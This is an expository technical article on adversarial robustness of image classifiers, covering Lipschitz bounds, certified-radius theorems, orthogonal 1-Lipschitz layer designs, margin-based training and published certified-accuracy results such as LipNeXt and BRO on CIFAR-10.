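# Smoothness and adversarial robustness: whether Lipschitz bounds make neural networks robust, and whether robustness needs small input gradients

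## What do robustness, Lipschitz constants and input gradients measure?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. One long-standing explanation is that the network isn't smooth enough. If its output can change quickly as its input changes, a tiny alteration may be enough to change the predicted class, so a network whose output changes slowly should resist such alterations. Other explanations involve curvature, which is how quickly that rate of change itself varies, or properties of the network's weights.

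### Perturbations and robust accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that would make a network predict a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, tailored perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. Robustness to adversarial examples is therefore a worst-case property, and a network's average behaviour under noise is a poor guide to it.

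The perturbation radius ε limits how much an attacker may change an input, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values per image, and the usual ℓ∞ radius there is 8/255. Changing every value by that much produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models. We can therefore infer little about robustness in one norm from a figure measured in the other.

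A classifier is robust at an input x for a radius ε if it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of x. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs where the classifier is both correct and robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in smoothness limits, gives these definitions.

Researchers cannot check every point within the radius, so they bound robust accuracy from above and below. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound. It counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate, a computed radius within which the prediction provably cannot change, is at least ε. The two bounds can be far apart. Brau and colleagues note that a network may be hard to fool without any way to prove it, and that a linear classifier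 is trivial to certify but may still be fragile.

AutoAttack is the standard tool for attacking networks to test their robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* because so many published defences had failed later tests. It combines four attacks: two follow the gradient of a loss uphill and adjust their step size automatically, a third also uses gradients, and the fourth only queries the network's outputs. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Older robustness numbers that weren't checked with a test this strong may therefore be too high.

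Adversarial training is the main empirical defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. They approximated the inner maximum by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the allowed radius. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy against an iterative attacker with full access to it. Results have improved since, but they remain well below ordinary accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, and their robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 ranges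 from 43.21% to 70.69%.

### Scores, margins and Lipschitz constants

The smoothness argument concerns the score function F, which maps an input to one score per class, because the predicted label jumps at a decision boundary and so has no useful rate of change. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is that score minus the next highest, and the prediction changes when another class closes this gap.

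The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with both points confined to a neighbourhood, for instance the ball of radius ε around one image. It can be much smaller than the global constant and can never exceed it.

For a differentiable function f with a single output, such as the difference between two class scores, the Lipschitz constant over a region equals the largest gradient norm there (strictly, the supremum, which the norms may approach without reaching). Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) give a short proof in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*. Along a straight line from x to x′, the total change in f is the sum of the changes over small steps, each at most the gradient norm times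 the step length. The ratio of output change to input change therefore cannot exceed the largest gradient norm on the line. This part of the proof needs a convex region, so that the line stays inside it. The Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than the supremum either, because some points have gradient norms arbitrarily close to it, and the ratio for a tiny step in the steepest direction from such a point approaches the gradient norm there.

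The norm of the gradient here is not always the norm of the perturbation. It is the dual norm, defined as the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can produce in a linear function with that gradient:

‖g‖\* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of g·δ

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, because an attacker who can change every input value by the same amount moves each one in whichever direction helps, and the effects add up. Suppose a score has a gradient of 0.01 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is about 0.55 and its ℓ1 norm is about 30.7. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003.

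Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. This gives the networks kinks where no gradient exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the result to such networks and to functions with several outputs. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm among them. Finding the region with the largest norm is hard, and Jordan and Dimakis also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the constant for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. In practice people compute upper bounds, which can support a robustness guarantee, or sample gradients at many points, which yields only a lower bound.

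Using the gradient at one point in place of the largest gradient nearby can make a prediction look more robust than it is. Suppose a classifier with two classes takes a single number x as input, and the first class's score exceeds the second's by cos(10x). At x = 0 this margin is 1 and its gradient is zero, but the margin falls to zero at x ≈ 0.157. The margin's Lipschitz constant is 10, which gives a sound but cautious bound that the prediction cannot flip before x = 0.1.

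The two readings differ because of input curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves or, for a smooth function, the size of the matrix of second derivatives. In the toy case, the input curvature at x = 0 is 100. Weight-space flatness is a separate property that describes how little the loss rises when the network's weights are perturbed and the input stays fixed.

### The loss gradient and the score gradient

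"Input gradient" can mean two quantities, and results about one need not hold for the other. The score gradient is the derivative of a score, or of the margin, with respect to the input. The loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input, so by the chain rule it also includes the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores.

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities p with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and then train on the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere; *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) sets out the steps. The chain rule then gives

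∇ₓ loss = Jᵀ(p − y)

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix whose rows are the score gradients of all the classes. So the loss gradient is a weighted sum of score gradients, and the weights depend on how wrong the network currently is.

With two classes and a correct prediction, the formula reduces to −(1 − p_true) times the gradient of the margin. If the margin is 10, then 1 − p_true is about 0.000045, so the loss gradient is about 22,000 times smaller than the margin gradient, even though the decision boundary is no further away. Croce and Hein showed how misleading this can be, using a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network's scores were so large that the computed loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and a standard gradient attack failed. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, the same attack measured the network's robustness much more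 accurately.

Score gradients don't have this problem, but their size depends on how the scores are scaled. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the gradients and the margin ten times larger without changing any decision, so gradients can only be called small relative to the margin.

### Where the smoothness argument came from

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in a paper that also bounded how much a neural network can enlarge the difference between two inputs. They treated the network as a chain of layers and bounded each layer separately. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and then applies a ReLU, the bound is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, because the ReLU never enlarges a difference. Multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound for the whole network.

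Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, range from 2.75 to 11. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, the product of these bounds is about 790,000. A bound that large allows a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the output by several hundred. The network could reach it only if each layer's most-stretched direction fed exactly into the next layer's, and Latorre and colleagues call the product bound loose and overly pessimistic. Szegedy and colleagues themselves note that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. They proposed penalising the layer bounds during training but did not test this.

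A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, not because they are too nonlinear, as many people had suspected. In a linear model with weights w, an attacker with ℓ∞ radius ε changes the output most by shifting each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. This changes the output by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. If the weights have average size m and there are n input values, the change is εmn, which grows with n even though each input value still changes by only ε.

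Their fast gradient sign method applies the same procedure to a deep network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, takes the sign of each entry, and changes each input value by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this step raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training the same kind of model on such examples reduced this error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on inputs with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

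That is good evidence that the gradient's direction carries information about where a network is weak, but weaker evidence that linearity is the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity premise directly and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This contradicts the strict form of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. The network could still be approximately linear there, because a function can bend often and still run roughly straight.

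### Three claims about smoothness

In a linear two-class model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the largest gradient equals the gradient at any training point. The distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm. For a given margin, smoothness and robustness are therefore equivalent. Real networks are nonlinear, so the argument separates into three claims that can be true or false independently.

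1. A Lipschitz bound is enough for robustness. The bound limits the gradient at every point of a region, and when it is small relative to the margin the guarantee is a matter of proof. What remains open is whether anyone can obtain a useful bound without giving up too much accuracy.

2. Small gradients at the training points are enough. The cosine case shows that this fails as a general statement. It might still hold for the networks that training actually produces, and Jordan and Dimakis mention the observation that networks with smaller gradient norms are more robust to attack. That is a correlation, and it could have other causes.

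3. Small gradients are necessary, so that no network can be robust while its gradients stay large relative to its margins. Mathematics alone does not require this. Let the first of two scores exceed the second by 2 + sin(1000x): the slope reaches 1,000, the margin never drops below 1, and the prediction never changes.

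## When does a Lipschitz bound guarantee that a prediction cannot change?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a perturbation of a given size can shrink the margin, so a perturbation too small to reduce the margin to zero cannot change the prediction. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention, has a finite Lipschitz constant, so merely having one does not help. A useful guarantee needs a proven upper bound L on the constant and a margin that is large compared with L.

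### The certificate theorem

Measure perturbations and vectors of scores in the same norm, ℓp, and suppose that the score function F obeys

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every input x and every perturbation δ. Write M(x) for the margin at x, and q for the conjugate exponent of p, which is the number satisfying 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then the prediction at x stays the same for every perturbation with

‖δ‖ < M(x) / (2^(1/q) · L)

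The right-hand side is the certificate. The factor in front of L is √2 in ℓ2, where q is 2, and 2 in ℓ∞, where q is 1.

To prove this, let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and Δ the change in the score vector, F(x + δ) − F(x). After the perturbation, the gap between their scores is the old gap, which is at least M(x), plus Δ_y − Δ_j. The difference Δ_y − Δ_j is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, the size of this dot product is at most the ℓq norm of that vector, which is 2^(1/q), times the ℓp norm of Δ, which is at most L‖δ‖. So the new gap is at least M(x) − 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖, which is positive for any perturbation below the certificate. Since j was arbitrary, no class can overtake y.

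The factor comes from the worst-case way to divide a limited change among the scores. In ℓ2, the score vector can move by at most L‖δ‖, and the gap shrinks most when the top score falls and one rival's score rises by the same amount. Each then moves by L‖δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖. In ℓ∞, both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖, so the gap can shrink by 2L‖δ‖.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the ℓ2 case and trained networks with it. They also gave a sharper variant for networks that end in a linear layer, which replaces √2 · L with the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers times the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If two classes have similar weight vectors, their scores rise and fall together, and the simpler formula would understate how much the input must change to reverse their order.

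A year earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had proved a local version that needs a gradient bound only near the input. It applies to score functions with continuous gradients. Choose a radius R and find the largest dual norm of ∇F_y − ∇F_j anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. Dividing the gap between the two scores by this number gives a safe radius, but only up to R, because the gradient bound says nothing about points outside the ball. So the certificate is

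max over R of min { R, min over j of [F_y(x) − F_j(x)] / [largest ‖∇F_y − ∇F_j‖\* within R of x] }

A larger R raises the cap but includes more points where the gradient may be steep, and the best R balances these two effects. The bound has no factor of √2 because it applies directly to the difference between two scores.

The cosine classifier from the previous section has margin cos(10x). At x = 0, the global Lipschitz constant of 10 certifies a radius of 0.1. Within a distance R of zero, the steepest slope is 10 sin(10R). Dividing the margin at zero by this slope gives R itself when R ≈ 0.111, so the local bound certifies that radius. Both radii are smaller than the true distance to the boundary, which is about 0.157. For a linear classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate equals the true distance.

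The guarantee holds whether or not the prediction is correct. A network that misclassifies an input by a wide margin will stay wrong throughout the certified radius, so certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions.

### Margin divided by L

A classifier whose two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.4 has a margin of 0.6. With perturbations measured in ℓ2, the certificate is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, if L = 1, and about 0.042 if L = 10. Multiplying every score by 10 in the network with L = 1 raises the margin to 6 and L to 10, so the certificate is still about 0.42.

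If we divide a network's scores by a known Lipschitz bound L, we get a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the same predictions and the same certificates. Knowing that a network is "1-Lipschitz" therefore tells us little about its robustness unless we also know how large its margins are on the same scale. For example, a network that gives every class the same score on every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but we cannot certify any of its predictions because its margins are also zero.

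For this reason, a smaller L makes a classifier more robust only if the margin doesn't shrink along with L, even though a smaller L by definition puts a tighter limit on how far the output can deviate. The common statement that a smaller L means more robustness leaves out this condition. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) states that a smaller L implies a tighter limit on the output's deviation "and thus greater robustness".

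A large margin also doesn't show that a prediction is robust unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Although its margin was about thirty times smaller, its guaranteed radius was more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network failed.

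Computing L for an ordinary network after training and applying the theorem doesn't give a useful guarantee. Szegedy and colleagues' layer figures for AlexNet give a bound on L of about 790,000, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius below 0.00001. That bound is loose, but ordinary training also does nothing to keep L small relative to the margin. Researchers therefore design the network so that they know L in advance, and then train it to produce large margins.

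### Building 1-Lipschitz layers

Szegedy and colleagues' product of layer bounds is at most 1 if each layer's bound is at most 1. ReLUs already meet this condition and biases don't affect it, so it is enough to keep the largest singular value of each weight matrix at or below 1.

Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value would be enough for the bound, but it would leave the other singular values below 1, so signals along those directions would shrink at every layer. A component multiplied by 0.9 at each of 30 layers shrinks to about 4% of its original size, and the network has to produce its margin from what remains. Orthogonal matrices (WᵀW = I) avoid this because all their singular values equal 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that the product bound can be tight when the weights are orthogonal or nearly so. Many 1-Lipschitz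 networks also replace ReLU with an activation that sorts pairs of values, because sorting preserves the vector's length.

There are three main ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. The oldest adds a penalty to the training loss. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalised the sum of squared differences between the entries of WᵀW and those of the identity. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.975, then 0.999. But the classification loss also changes the weights, and there is time for only a few correction steps after each update. The matrices therefore end up only close to orthogonal, and small errors multiply across layers. If each of 20 layers had a largest singular value of 1.05, the product bound would be 2.65, and certificates that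 assumed L = 1 could be 2.65 times too large.

Parameterisation removes the error by never letting the optimiser touch W itself. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal matrix. The matrix exponential is one such formula:

1. Start with any square matrix θ.
2. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. Transposing A changes its sign, so A is skew-symmetric.
3. Compute W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …
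4. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(Aᵀ), which equals exp(−A), and this is the inverse of exp(A). So WᵀW = I, whatever θ was.

In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and t and −t off the diagonal, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. Gradient descent on θ then adjusts the angle. After training, the user can compute W once, store it and discard θ, so predictions take no more computation than in an ordinary network.

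Convolutional layers, which slide one small grid of weights across an image, take more work to make orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolutions apply a truncated exponential series directly to the convolution and must recompute it for every input. Another method uses the Fourier transform to turn a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal.

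Lai, Huang and colleagues took the Fourier route in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Their map from θ to W is

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

The product after the 2 is the projection onto the space spanned by θ's columns. Subtracting this projection twice from a vector flips the part that lies in that space and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. θ must have fewer columns than rows, since otherwise the formula flips the whole vector and W is just −I.

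The third approach trains W directly but changes the optimiser. W starts out orthogonal, and each update keeps it orthogonal, which an ordinary gradient step would not do. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the product WᵀG has a symmetric part, which would stretch W, and a skew-symmetric part S, which would only rotate it. The optimiser discards the symmetric part and replaces W with W · exp(−ηS), where η is the step size. The result is orthogonal because the exponential is orthogonal, for the reason given above, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. This is called manifold optimisation because the orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices.

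Hu and colleagues trained a network called LipNeXt in this way. Calculating a full matrix exponential at every step would take too much computation, but the steps of a large network are small, and for small matrices the first few terms of the series are nearly exact. They use terms up to A²/2 for the smallest updates and add one or two more for larger ones. The remaining errors accumulate, so at the end of every epoch they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without that correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

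Manifold optimisation works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them by one position up, down, left or right, and multiplies by the transpose of the matrix. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%, because information could no longer travel between positions.

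Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, don't fit any of these schemes. They compare inputs by multiplying them together, so their slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have built substitutes with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for margin

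With L fixed at 1, the margin alone determines the certified radius. A 1-Lipschitz network trained only to classify correctly may do so by tiny margins, in which case its certified radii will be valid but close to zero. The constraint can also keep margins small by limiting what the network can express, as *LiST* (2026) notes. The loss therefore has to reward large margins explicitly.

Before computing the training loss, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · cL to the score of every class except the correct one, where c is the radius they want to certify. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original margin is at least √2 · cL, which is the condition for certifying a radius of c. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 1.4 and L = 1, a target radius of 36/255 adds about 0.2 to the lower score, and the correct class still leads. A target radius of 0.5 adds about 0.71,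 which puts the wrong class ahead, so the image counts as misclassified and training pushes for a larger margin. If c is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every input the same scores.

They tested this on a small network for images of 28 by 28 pixels. The median certified ℓ2 radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with Lipschitz-margin training, larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 with which an attack fooled the ordinary network. The gap between the certified radii and the perturbations that the attack found also shrank. The attack's median perturbation was about 80 times the median certified radius in the ordinary network, but after Lipschitz-margin training the perturbations were typically only 1.72 times as large as the certified radii.

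In a second test, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared methods that only restrain the weights with one that also rewards a larger margin. They trained a 16-layer network in four ways on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and attacked each version with the same gradient-based attack, limited to 100 iterations. The entries are accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius.

| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
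|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (ordinary training) | 98.31 | 72.38 | 20.98 | 2.02 |
| Parseval penalty | 98.30 | 71.35 | 17.92 | 0.94 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.27 | 73.66 | 20.35 | 1.39 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38 | 86.90 | 55.11 | 17.69 |

The two penalties on the weights did no better overall than ordinary weight decay, although Cisse and colleagues had reported notable improvements on adversarial examples for Parseval networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer two reasons. The penalties do nothing to enlarge the margin, and the network contains batch normalisation, which rescales the signal after each layer. By the rescaling argument, shrinking the weights then leaves the function much as it was. Tsuzuku and colleagues used a fairly weak attack to compare their own method with competitors, so the absolute figures may be too high. The lack of any clear gain from the penalties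 is harder to attribute to the weak attack, since a stronger one would only lower those figures further.

Many later losses refine the handicap by adding a temperature, a number t that divides all the scores before the softmax. An ordinary network can reduce its cross-entropy loss by making all its scores larger, which doesn't improve the certificate. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so its scores stay small and the temperature determines how much extra margin still reduces the loss. In a two-class problem, a margin of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 65% at t = 1 and 92% at t = 1/4. At the lower temperature, the loss is already low and extra margin reduces it less. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, set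 both the temperature and the handicap to 1/4, which corresponds to a target radius of about 0.18.

GloRo, another training method, adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · Lε, and trains on all the classes with ordinary cross-entropy. The network abstains exactly when it cannot certify its prediction at radius ε. A successor called EMMA, which Hu and colleagues used for LipNeXt, adjusts the added term for each image according to which rival class is closest. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the reward for images whose margin is already large, so that training focuses on images that still lack a certificate.

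### Certified accuracy so far

Papers on 1-Lipschitz networks usually report certified robust accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. These radii are small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.6 to certify 108/255, so the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.4 is only just certified at that radius.

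LipNeXt's January 2026 results appear to be the highest published for certificates of this kind. Hu and colleagues compare it with the Block Reflector Orthogonal network (BRO). The CIFAR-10 figures below are percentages of test images. "Generated images" means that the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
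|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At nearly equal size and without extra data, LipNeXt's lead over BRO grows with the radius, from 0.6 points to 3.4. With generated images, LipNeXt leads by only 1.3 points at the largest radius, despite having more than seven times as many parameters. AOL, an older network with nearly orthogonal layers, certifies 49.0% at 108/255, more than any other network in the comparison trained without generated images. However, its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 71.6%, and it does worse than LipNeXt at the two smaller radii. A ranking at one radius can therefore depend as much on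 where a method concentrated its margin as on how good the method is.

Certified accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.2% at 36/255 and 28.3% at 108/255 with generated images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, a LipNeXt network certifies 35.0% and 18.0% at the same radii without generated images. On ImageNet itself, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% at 36/255, with 57.0% accuracy on unperturbed images. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3% over earlier work. That is true relative to BRO without generated images, which certifies 37.6%, but BRO with generated images reaches 40.7% with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where it certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network.

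These percentages are lower bounds on robust accuracy, provided that L is at most 1 in the software. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found errors in GloRo's reference code that break the guarantee. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were more common than this figure permits. A frequent weak point is the power method, which estimates the largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates L and inflates the certificate. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, though they do not report an actual failure. It trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout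 the computation.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, as the best certified methods for ℓ2. Their certificates use a different norm and radius from the AutoAttack figures quoted earlier, which are for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate also holds in ℓ∞, but on CIFAR-10 the radius shrinks by a factor of √3072, about 55, so a certificate of 108/255 in ℓ2 covers changes of only about 2/255 per value. To cover 8/255, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of about 2.5. The difference between LipNeXt's 55.8% and the best of those AutoAttack figures therefore doesn't measure how much robust accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

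A fairer comparison uses one network and one norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.029 for more than half of the SVHN test images with their margin-trained network. The same network classified 55.11% of the images correctly under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about 17 times larger. The gap may come partly from a weak attack and partly from an overcautious certificate, but these two figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

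## Must the whole network be smooth, or only the region near the data?

To certify one image, we only need to bound the network's slope within the certified radius of that image. A 1-Lipschitz network meets a much stricter requirement, because its designers limit every layer and so bound the slope at every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like images. Penalties on the size of the weights are also meant to limit the slope everywhere, but they don't guarantee a bound.

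Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, lay out the argument that large weights make a network fragile. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. According to this argument, large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which gives it a large local constant around the images. The scores then change sharply near an image, so a small perturbation changes the prediction. Liang and Huang argue that large layer norms need not produce a large global constant, and that a large global constant need not produce a large local one. Even when the local constant is large, a small perturbation may not change the prediction, as the earlier example with margin 2 + sin(1000x) shows.

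### From layer norms to the global constant

Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two features by 1,000 and the second by zero, and the next layer multiplies the first by zero and the second by 1,000. Each layer has norm 1,000, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1,000,000, but the output is zero for every input.

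This network is useless as a classifier, but it is an extreme case of the mismatch between layers that makes Szegedy and colleagues' product bound loose.

The proof does not establish whether shrinking the norms helps in practice, so Liang and Huang trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and shrank their layer norms in three ways, without changing the architectures. Weight decay penalises the squared weights. Singular value clipping lowers any singular value above a ceiling to that ceiling. Norm decay, their own method, adds each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm to the training loss. Under AutoAttack, all these networks had essentially zero robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the networks at a radius of 1/255.

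The table below gives robust accuracy in per cent. The four middle columns show each method's strongest setting in Liang and Huang's main comparison, and the last column shows the best result from all 16 settings.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
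| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest setting lowered robust accuracy in every case. Under ℓ∞ norm decay, ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 37.0% to 20.0%, while its accuracy on unperturbed images barely changed (93.2% to 93.0%). Moderate settings sometimes helped. Robust accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.5% for VGG-11 under ℓ1 norm decay, and to 43.2% for ResNet-18 when its singular values were at most 1.5. But the best of 16 settings will often beat the baseline slightly by chance, and for RegNetX-200MF none of the 16 beat it.

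Liang and Huang suggest that the penalties leave the network less freedom, so it stays accurate by becoming less smooth near the images. A simpler possibility is that the penalised networks didn't become smoother at all. The penalties applied to the convolutional and fully connected layers but not to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In some runs the norms of the batch normalisation layers exploded, which Liang and Huang think compensated for the shrinking of the other layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the failure of weight penalties in their experiments. These results are therefore good evidence against penalising layer norms as a defence, but weaker evidence about smoothness itself, because nobody knows how smooth the penalised networks were relative to their margins.

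Liang and Huang also made the same four architectures robust with three kinds of adversarial training, then measured the ℓ∞ norm of every layer. The norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, and the increase was clearest in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. Layer norms are therefore a poor guide to which of two networks is more robust.

### An unstable network with small weights

Small layer norms can mislead too. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that a network with batch normalisation can have an enormous Lipschitz constant even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so has norm 1. For suitable weights, a network with m layers has a Lipschitz constant of at least

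C · exp(γm)

where C and γ are positive numbers that don't depend on the depth. The proof works without any nonlinear activation, and it extends to ReLU networks.

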